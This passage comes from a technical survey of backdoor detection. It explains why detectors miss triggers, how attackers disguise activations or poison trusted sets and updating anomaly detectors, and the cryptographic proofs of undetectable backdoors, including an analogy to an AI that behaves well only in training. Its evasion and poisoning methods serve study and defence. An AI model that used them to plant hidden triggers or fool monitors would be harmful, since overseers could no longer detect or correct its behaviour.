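Despite its AUROC of 0.76, this detector misses more than nine in ten triggers at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a separation of 0.2, it hardly does better than raising alarms at random, which would catch 1% of triggers. The bound covers every formula for turning T into a score, so the defender can beat it only by measuring something other than T.

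Pichler and colleagues give an example in which each data point is a pair of numbers with a label, and the detector measures the data along only one direction. They constructed a backdoor that changes the classifier's decisions but leaves the distribution along that direction unchanged. Even when they backdoored half of the 150 data points, the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it raised no alarm. The data points differed clearly in other directions, which the detector did not measure.

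### Inputs that look ordinary

A yellow sticker on a sign covers few pixels, so it barely changes the picture's brightness or its distance from the nearest trusted picture. A generative model might even give the picture a higher density with the sticker, since Glow gave higher densities to plainer pictures. These scores describe the whole picture, but the backdoor can depend on any detail the network can recognise.

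Triggers that cover the whole picture can also be hard to notice. According to *SoK*, WaNet, the attack that warps pictures slightly, is well hidden in the picture but not in the activations. Only 9 of the 183 defence papers that *SoK* reviewed report measuring how well the attacks were hidden, and most of the papers test visible patches. A high detection rate on visible patches may be weak evidence that a defence can detect less visible triggers.

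### Activations that overlap

Detectors that read activations would catch WaNet if triggered pictures always had distinctive activations. They often do, but ordinary training doesn't require it. Training rewards the network for giving the label in the training data, and the network can label a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" without producing distinctive activations in the layer that the detector reads. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that distinctive activations appear across many kinds of attack, but also found working backdoors that largely lack them.

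In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test with disguised activations, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.943 to 0.660. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, this greater overlap would reduce the detection rate at 1% false alarms from about 46% to 4%. The real scores may not have followed such curves, but the example shows that a detector with a moderate AUROC can detect very little at a usable threshold.

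### Too few poisoned examples, or too many

Spectral signatures can fail when poisoned examples are either rare or too common. *SoK* tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training pictures each. In the table below, the middle column is calculated for an attacker who relabels randomly chosen pictures as one class. The last column shows the remaining attack success rate, averaged over several attacks and network designs.

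| Poisoning rate in the whole dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate after spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41% |
| 1% | 50% | 64% |
| 5% | 84% | 80% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% |

At the two highest rates, most pictures with the target label are poisoned, so a method that treats the minority as suspicious may discard clean pictures and keep the poisoned ones. This is probably only part of the explanation, because more poison also makes the backdoor stronger, and one of the attacks left labels unchanged. A low poisoning rate for the dataset can still mean a very high rate for one class. A builder who knows roughly how many speed-limit signs to expect could notice the surplus by counting labels, without looking at any activations.

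### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Counting labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters pictures but keeps their correct labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the label "cat". The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Each altered picture was at least somewhat realistic and had the right label, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

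An attacker may not need to alter any training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 networks towards the label "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in normally trained models. These are the natural Trojans that complicated TrojAI's scans.

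Methods from robust statistics can find planted outliers because they rely on an assumption about the clean data, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so the same set of pictures could come from an attacker who added hats to cats or from people who photographed their cats in hats. A detector must give the same answer in both cases because the data is identical, so it is wrong in one of them.

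A defender may still be able to detect a trigger by making further assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues list several that existing defences rely on, each of which can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples have separate activations, and others that the trigger is small. One method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Others assume that a network can learn the task from common features alone, so that no small group of examples matters much. The argument also concerns only what a defender can learn from the data, so a car maker that knows which pictures its own staff took has further evidence.

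### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. By strength they mean how much one more example with the feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it. If g(k) is the average output when the training set contains k examples with the feature, then its strength is

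s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose we train the sign classifier many times with different numbers of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", and get the following invented results.

| Stickered examples in training | Stickered stop signs that the network calls "speed limit" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 200 | 95% |

Between 20 and 40 examples, each additional example raises the result by an average of 2.5 percentage points. A background feature such as grass would have a much smaller effect. Above 60 examples, the sticker's strength is zero because the backdoor already works as well as it can.

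The reason for the assumption is that a successful backdoor must make g rise a lot. The sticker has almost no effect before the attack and controls the answer afterwards, so the curve has to be steep somewhere. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. That is sensible if the aim is to remove dangerous shortcuts, but less satisfactory for a car maker that wants to know about sabotage, because an attacker may be content with a weaker backdoor.

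To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of the data. For each picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that picture based on which pictures it was trained on. They used these formulas to search for groups of pictures that strongly affect the network's outputs on one another. The defence removes the pictures that appear most often in such groups and trains a new network on the rest.

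The researchers first checked the assumption itself in eight tests, using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned. Strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven tests, but only 0.61 in the eighth. In that test, half of the data already contained enough poison for the backdoor to work fully, so extra poisoned examples made no difference. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99. A defender would not know that the subsets were too large, and might have to try several sizes.

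The search, which uses no information about which pictures are poisoned, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96. This was enough to disable the backdoors. The next table shows the retrained model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger for two of the tests.

| Defence | 1.5% poisoned, changed labels | 10% poisoned, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 52.1% |
| SPECTRE | 20.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 71.9% |
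| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2% | 71.3% |
| Strongest feature | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests, and the new method did better in the other two, both of which used a simple clean-label attack. The new method also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The tests used standard attacks, not the hats that motivated the argument, so they don't show whether the method would separate a planted hat from a natural one, and few car makers could afford to train the 100,000 networks needed to find out.

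### What made backdoors detectable in TrojAI

A TrojAI team at Indiana University tried to explain in general terms why some backdoors are easier to detect. It compared two distributions of inputs and answers, one for the normal task and one for what the backdoored model has in effect learned. The team measured the gap between them as a total variation distance, and showed that in an idealised case it is at most

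β × Pr(B) / Z.

Pr(B) is the probability that a normal input is one the trigger would work on. β is how common triggered inputs are in what the model has learned, relative to how common those original inputs are in normal data. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is close to 1 when triggered inputs are rare. If stop signs make up 20% of inputs, the trigger works on all of them and β is 0.1, the distance is at most about 0.02. If the trigger works on only one stop sign in twenty, the limit falls to about 0.001.

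Reese and colleagues relate these quantities to practical properties of a backdoor. A trigger that still works after slight changes affects more inputs, which increases the minimum distance. Side effects, where the backdoored model answers differently from a clean one even without the trigger, also increase it. The distance is also greater when the trigger makes an input much rarer in normal data or changes the answer more. A backdoor that works only on exactly the right input, with no side effects, should therefore be harder to find.

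*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang and Wang, 2022) found on several datasets that backdoors with a greater distance were easier to detect. The distance helps explain past results, but a defender can't calculate it for a suspicious model without knowing the trigger.

TrojAI's evaluators also tested the detectors under varied conditions. Many detectors still worked with a new architecture or source dataset. They were much more sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the model's accuracy, the kind of trigger and the amount of noise. Large networks doing simple tasks also offered more room to hide a backdoor.

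*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in three detectors of backdoored text classifiers. On models from a TrojAI contest, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoors. Yan and colleagues then trained their own models on poisoned data, more or less intensively than usual. Either change made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the detection rate of a detector that uses weight statistics fell from 100% to 0%. That detector had been trained on models with typical training settings, and the new models' weights looked quite different. Yan and colleagues suggest adding more varied models to the detector's training set, but did not test this.

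### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Contest organisers usually leave out backdoors that often fail, although such backdoors may be good enough for a real attacker. If a trigger works 10% of the time and the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. TrojAI's evaluators therefore went back to models they had excluded from two contests because the attack success rate was too low.

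The first contest used models that answer questions about a text. The evaluators measured the attack's success with an F1 score, which is 1 when the model's answer fully matches the attacker's. The contest required a score above 0.75, but most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators tested the excluded models with every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, so the detectors worked almost as well as before.

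The results were worse for detectors from a 2024 contest with large language models, which required every trigger to have an attack success rate above 95%. The four best detectors achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 in the contest, but some did much worse on models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to roughly the level of guessing. The test included only 12 of these models, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a perfect contest score evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will find a backdoor that works less reliably.

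### Combining different signals

A detector can sometimes find a hidden trigger by measuring something the attacker did not disguise. For example, functional attribution does not use activations, and it still worked on the model with disguised activations, though the attacker had not designed that disguise to evade it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present it as a complement to existing detectors.

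Combining several measurements can also help when each one is weak. If each has a separation of 1 between clean and triggered pictures, and their random variation is independent, the best combination of n measurements has a separation of √n.

| Independent measurements | Combined separation | Triggers detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |

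Real measurements are rarely independent. If two scores always rise and fall together, as two of EleutherAI's detectors nearly did, the second adds no information. A score based on the picture or the weights may therefore add more than another score based on the same activations.

TrojAI provides some evidence for this. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors improved results on the test models, and that combinations across teams did better than those from a single team. But the benefit varied on models the evaluators had held back. Combining detectors can make overfitting worse, because the program that weighs their scores also has to learn from example models.

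A trigger that is hidden from one kind of measurement may still show up in another. *SoK* describes the Adap-Blend attack as well hidden in the activations but not in the picture, the reverse of WaNet. A defender who checked both might catch either attack. But *SoK* also mentions Grond, an attack that is well hidden in the input, the activations and the weights, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to make a backdoored model look exactly like a clean one.

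### Tests against an attacker who knows the detector

Since the attacker chooses the trigger, a realistic test should include an attacker who knows which detector the defender will use. Pichler and colleagues argue that this attacker should move last, because in practice attackers can adapt to a published defence, while the defender must commit to one beforehand. According to *SoK*, about 58% of the 183 defence papers consider such an attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

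Some detectors perform fairly well in these tests. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) reports that an informed attacker made detection harder, but that its own measure of detection performance stayed above 85%. However, the defence's designers also designed the attack, and they had less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a weakness. Tests by an independent team would be more convincing, especially if that team could try several attacks and publish the ones that worked.

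Defences should be tested against simple attacks as well as informed ones. *SoK* found that one defence, which groups training data by compatibility, left the basic *BadNets* attack with a 94% success rate on CIFAR-100. *SoK* also repeated the same *BadNets* test ten times and found that the remaining attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good result could be luck.

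## When the detector itself is corrupted

An attacker who knows the detector can corrupt it as well as choose a trigger to suit it. A detector learns what is normal from data, so anyone who can influence that data can influence what it flags. The attacker may slip examples into the trusted set before the builder uses it, or into live data later if the detector keeps updating. A detector that reads a model's activations also depends on whoever trained that model, even when the trusted set is clean.

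### A contaminated trusted set

Suppose the contractor who built the sign classifier also supplied the 999 pictures that the car maker uses as its trusted set. Under the conformal rule with a 1% false-alarm rate, a new picture has to score among the top ten to raise an alarm. Suppose also that stop signs with a yellow sticker always score higher than clean signs. With a clean trusted set, the detector would flag every stop sign with a sticker.

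Now let m of the 999 trusted pictures carry the sticker. A new stickered sign is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 stickered signs, and it raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten. If m is at least 9, the chance of an alarm is therefore 10/(m + 1).

| Stickered pictures in the trusted set | Share of the trusted set | Stickered signs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 100% |
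| 19 | 1.9% | 50% |
| 99 | 9.9% | 10% |

Contamination moves only the threshold in this example, but it can also change the scores. If a nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the 50th nearest stored example, 49 stored stickered pictures are too few to make new ones look normal, but 50 similar ones are enough. Fifty pictures are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A few bad examples have less effect on scores that average over the whole trusted set, which may be why functional attribution still worked fairly well with some triggered pictures in its trusted set.

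An attacker may also want more false alarms, so that the operators switch the detector off. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes such an attack on a spam filter, which is a trained classifier and not an anomaly detector. Adding 101 messages to the 10,000 the filter had learned from made it reject so much legitimate mail that it was unusable.

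### Hiding an attack in normal variation

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied poisoning of a detector that monitors traffic on a computer network. Their experiments, which Nelson's dissertation reports in detail, used data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes and 144 flows of traffic between them. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which traffic normally varies most. Its anomaly score is the squared size of the part of the traffic that those directions don't explain. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, usually produces a high score.

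The attacker adds junk traffic of varying volume to one flow while the detector is learning, so the detector learns to treat variation in that flow as normal. When the attacker later sends a flood of traffic along the same flow, the anomaly score stays low. Defenders use the same effect in spectral signatures, where the extra variance reveals the poisoned examples.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic at their own entry point increased the miss rate to 28% by raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew all the traffic on the network, including future traffic, increased it to 38% with the same rise in traffic. No real attacker could know that much, and Nelson included this one to find the limits of the method.

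The defence, also called Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the outlier-resistant measure that Neural Cleanse uses, and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. For any given amount of junk traffic, attackers evaded Antidote about half as often as they evaded the original detector. Antidote's average AUROC was slightly lower on clean data but already higher at 5% junk traffic.

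This comparison may overstate Antidote's robustness. The all-knowing attacker chose junk traffic that was close to optimal against the original detector, and that traffic had little effect on Antidote. Someone who optimised an attack against Antidote might do better.

### How far an updating detector can drift

Normal conditions change, so many builders let their detectors keep learning. Nelson became interested in the risk of malicious training data after he and his colleagues designed an email virus detector without considering it. He then analysed a much simpler detector to find out how much data an attacker would need to corrupt it.

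This detector stores n normal points and calculates their mean. It flags any new point more than a distance r from the mean, and adds every other point to its data. The radius r stays fixed. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a harmful web request 4r from the mean has to move the mean 3r towards it, a distance of D = 3 radii. The detector discards whatever it flags, so each point the attacker adds must lie within r of the current mean. The attacker moves the mean furthest by placing each point right at the edge, in the direction of the harmful request.

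If the detector keeps all its data, each new point matters less than the one before. The first moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the mean has moved by

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

radii. Rearranging this gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the number of points grows exponentially with the distance.

With a fixed window, the detector removes one point for every point it adds. In the simplest version, it subtracts the current mean in place of an actual old point. Every new point then moves the mean by r/n, regardless of how many came before, so D = i/n and the attacker needs only i = nD points.

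| Distance moved, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps all data (n = 1,000) | Points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph published the exponential result in 2006, and it also appears in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues. The result for a fixed window comes from Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They found that removing a random point gives the same answer on average. In simulations, the mean still moved at a steady rate when the detector removed the stored point nearest to the new one, a rule that seems safer because it keeps the data varied. With many dimensions, the mean moved even faster than under the simplest rule. Removing the oldest point shouldn't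 help either, since the oldest points lie near the starting position and losing them lets the mean move forward.

The exponential result offers limited reassurance because a detector that has stored 20,000 points also adapts very slowly when honest users change their habits, so it has lost most of the benefit of updating. A larger fixed window is a compromise. Doubling n doubles the number of points an attacker needs, but it also slows adaptation to honest changes.

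These calculations assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state and supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov consider the first assumption reasonable, because someone who can watch the same traffic can build a good copy of the detector. The second is usually too pessimistic, and relaxing it gives a much stronger guarantee.

### Slow poisoning over several weeks

The Abilene team also tested gradual poisoning on a detector that was retrained each week on the previous week's traffic. Before each retraining, the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged. The attacker increased the traffic on the affected links by 5% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of floods. To achieve this in a single week, the attacker would have needed an increase of about 18%, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

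Discarding flagged traffic did little to prevent this, because the attacker was gradually changing the detector that flagged it. At this growth rate, the detector rejected only around 5% of the junk. With 2% growth a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, compared with more than 50% for the original detector. When the junk grew faster, Antidote began to reject more of it, and after several weeks its detection rate improved again.

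These multi-week results come from simulated traffic with stable patterns. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. An operator there would find it hard to tell slow poisoning from ordinary drift.

Industrial plants have the same problem. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks on detectors that keep learning while they monitor industrial control systems. At the waterworks, for example, an attacker who had tampered with the flow sensor could make it report slightly less water each week. A detector that updated on these readings would learn that high power and low flow go together, and would stop treating a blocked pump as unusual.

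### Reading activations from a backdoored model

A detector can be corrupted even if the builder checks every picture in the trusted set and freezes the detector. If the detector scores the sign classifier's activations, the contractor who trained the classifier also controlled what the detector measures. The contractor could disguise the activations that the trigger produces, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues did to evade the Mahalanobis score. The trusted pictures would still be clean and the distances correct, but the distances would be little help in telling whether a sign had a sticker.

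An attacker can also target the detector's ability to recognise unfamiliar objects. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) reports that a backdoored outlier detector's AUROC on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, fell from 84.1% without triggers to 2.3% with them. At 2.3%, the detector nearly always rated anomalies as more normal than normal pictures. A buyer who tested the backdoored detector on ordinary anomalies, without triggers, would have seen nothing wrong. These figures come from a preprint by the attack's designers.

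None of seven backdoor defences restored the detector. After each one, its AUROC when triggers were present was still only 0.092 to 0.158. The defences were built to correct a classifier's labels, so they may leave the scores that separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures largely unchanged.

### Protecting the trusted set and limiting updates

The most direct way to protect the trusted set is to collect it separately. The car maker's own staff can photograph the signs, store the pictures where the contractor can't change them, and record who added each one. This protects against a dishonest contractor, but not against a dishonest employee or a sticker that was already on a sign. The mathematical results above also depend on clean starting data, since Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector's first n points are all harmless.

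Freezing the detector after that stops an attacker from moving the baseline. But a frozen detector can't adapt to drift in normal conditions, which is why builders update their thresholds, and the Abilene data suggest that this drift can be severe. A hospital that replaces its scanner every few years could freeze its detector between replacements, but a network operator may have to update every week. The operator could still keep a frozen copy and investigate when the two detectors start to give different results. The comparison would show how far the baseline had moved since somebody last checked it, though not whether an attack was the cause.

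If the detector has to learn from live data, the builder can limit how much of the data any one source supplies. Suppose the attacker provides a share ν of the new points and the rest are normal points centred on the original mean. Once the mean has moved D radii, each normal point pulls it back by D × r/n on average, while each of the attacker's points pushes it forward by r/n. The mean stops moving when the two balance:

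ν = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 20%, the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is 1. Moving the mean by 3 radii, as in the earlier example, requires 75% of the data. Limiting the attacker's share of the data protects the detector far better than keeping all past data, which only slows the attack.

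The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. If the mean moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting normal points on the far side, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore add a limit α on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms exceed it, the detector goes back to a safe earlier state. The average movement is then at most

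(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler calculation. They tested their analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits. They report that the experiments confirmed the bounds and showed that the protection is practical. To enforce the limit, an operator has to know which flagged points are false alarms, so a separately collected set of normal examples is useful here too.

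A limit on each source works only if the operator can tell sources apart. An attacker with a thousand accounts may look like a thousand customers who each supply very little. The operator can also judge contributions by their content. *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes work at the security company F-Secure on a detector that combines models from many clients and discards suspicious contributions. But a contribution that changes the model only slightly may not look suspicious, as the slow attacks on Abilene's detector showed.

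Robust statistics can reduce the effect of whatever gets past these limits, as they did in Antidote. They offer less protection when the attacker supplies most of the data, because the median then describes the attacker's points. They also can't fix a detector that reads activations from a backdoored model, since all the measurements may be misleading in the same way.

For that problem, the builder needs a detector that shares no components with the suspect model. The car maker could train a separate network on its own pictures, or buy one from a supplier with no connection to the contractor, and use that network's activations to score each sign. The contractor could not then directly train the network the detector relies on. But the independent network has not learned the backdoor, so it may treat a stickered stop sign as an ordinary one and raise no alarm. The car maker could still compare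 the two networks' labels, and a disagreement between "stop" and "speed limit" would be reason enough to slow the car.

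## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

The car maker's last resort is to compare the suspect network's labels with those of an independent one. This is one of the few checks that have been proved to work, though only for some models and some attackers. Other proofs show that no efficient scan of the model can detect certain backdoors. A test is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A test that has to try all 2ⁿ possible keys is not efficient, and no computer could finish it for n = 256.

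### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

According to *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the first definition of a neural-network backdoor was informal and did not guarantee that the backdoor would escape detection. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave a formal definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm replaces the agreed training procedure with one that produces both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the firm can reverse the decision on any application by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

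The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart. If a test reports a backdoor for 50.1% of backdoored classifiers and 50.0% of honest ones, its advantage is 0.1 percentage points. The definition requires every efficient test's advantage to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows, where n is now a security setting such as the length of the key. A backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is one such test.

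The results depend on what the tester can see.

| | Tester can only send inputs | Tester sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use one to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor. In a simpler version, n bits derived from the input have to match a secret pattern, and a random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is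 128, a billion random inputs have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including a match. This result doesn't cover a bank that examines the weights, because the bank might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures.

The stronger result covers random Fourier features, a method in which the hidden layer computes cosines with random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest firm follows the procedure except that it draws the weights from a distribution with a hidden structure. Detecting that structure would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would therefore fail here unless they could also solve these problems. A similar result for a hidden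 layer of ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

Neither result about weights covers a deep network whose layers have all been trained, like the sign classifier. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof doesn't help a bank that relies on the firm to choose the training procedure.

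The bank also can't count on further training to remove a backdoor. An attacker can rewrite any network as a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The 2022 work left open to what extent the random-feature backdoors can survive further training.

### Hidden backdoors and visible triggers

A defender at run time can examine the triggered input, which a tester who scans the model before use doesn't have. In the backdoor for random Fourier features, attackers add the same secret key to every input they alter. A bank that had both the original and altered versions of one application could subtract one from the other to recover the key, even though no efficient scan of the weights would have revealed it.

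Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied run-time detection because of the 2022 results. They define it as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
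4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs, and has to say which case it is.

Both functions must come from a class fixed in advance, such as decision trees of a certain size. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if some method lets the defender win nearly always, whatever the attacker does.

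### Checking against an independently learned model

Suppose the honest function is always right and the defender has independently learned a second model that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The defender raises an alarm whenever the two disagree.

| Input | Suspect function | Second model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | Right on 99% | No alarm |
| Ordinary | Right | Wrong on 1% | False alarm |
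| Trigger | Wrong | Right on 99% | Trigger caught |
| Trigger | Wrong | Wrong on 1% | Trigger missed |

The method catches 99% of triggers because the trigger is chosen at random, so the second model is no more likely to be wrong on it than on any other input. An attacker who could choose the trigger might train a similar model and pick an input that model gets wrong. Among a million possible inputs, the attacker would have about 10,000 to choose from. If the defender's model made the same mistake on that input, the method would never detect the trigger.

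Real triggers don't fit the game exactly, because a stop sign with a yellow square is not a random draw from ordinary signs. The square can also confuse a clean network. Judging by the accuracy Gu and colleagues reported, their clean and backdoored networks disagreed on at least 80.7% of signs with the square. If each network misread 10% of signs without the square, they could disagree on up to 20% of those signs. Comparing the networks would still be useful, but the error rates would be far higher than 1%.

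The defender doesn't need correct labels, because the second model can learn from the suspect function's own answers. This works because a rare backdoor seldom appears in a small sample. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the chance that 1,000 random examples include a changed answer is at most 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues use samples of about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps this chance to about one in five, then repeat the process with new samples and take a majority vote. So if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can detect triggers in functions from that class, provided ε is small enough.

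If the defender has unlimited computing power, its lowest achievable chance of losing depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. This chance grows in proportion to dε until it reaches 50%, the chance of losing by guessing. The proof shows that it is at most about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that is 1.5%. But at an ε of one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on a great many inputs, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors.

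The order of the moves also matters. One example is the class of functions that answer yes to exactly one input, for which d is 1. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could make f answer yes only to x*, and f* only to some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function with one random special input and, almost always, a different random input to judge, so no method could beat a coin toss. Having the attacker choose f before x* is drawn at random prevents this, because they can no longer give f a special answer at x* and then present its removal as a backdoor.

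### Detection from the path through a decision tree

For decision trees, a defender can avoid learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k tests deep, so the defender raises an alarm when the input takes an unusually long path.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the alarm goes off when an input takes 20 or more questions to reach a leaf. An ordinary input raises an alarm with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches its leaf in 19 questions or fewer in both the honest and the backdoored tree, the two paths together fix at most 38 bits. At least 1/2³⁸ of all inputs then follow both paths and get different answers from the two trees. A backdoor that changes a smaller fraction of answers must give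 the trigger a long path in at least one tree. Because the trigger is chosen at random, its path is rarely long in the honest tree, so it is nearly always long in the backdoored one.

This check takes no longer than running the tree once. It is similar to mechanistic anomaly detection in that it examines how the model reached its answer, but it is simple and provable. Extending it is difficult. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives every combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time on random data. A detector that looked for rare activity in each component separately would find nothing, even when the trigger was present.

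### Obfuscated programs

Christiano and colleagues also prove that run-time detection can be impossible for an efficient defender. The result concerns Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations that can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, when two programs behave the same way, no efficient test can tell which of them a rewritten program came from.

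The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, so the defender can't learn what the right answer to the trigger would be. The backdoor changes only one answer out of 2ⁿ, and obfuscation hides that change in the circuit. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger and the complete circuit, because extracting the necessary information from the circuit takes too long. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because ε is tiny compared with 1/d.

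The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits, and Christiano and colleagues think this is unlikely. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. More information about how a model was made could help with detection, since anyone with the secret used to build the backdoored circuit in the proof could easily recognise the trigger.

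Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only during training. They find defences based on learning unsatisfying because nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, and a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They have more hope for methods that examine the mechanism, but have few examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

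A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The technique comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

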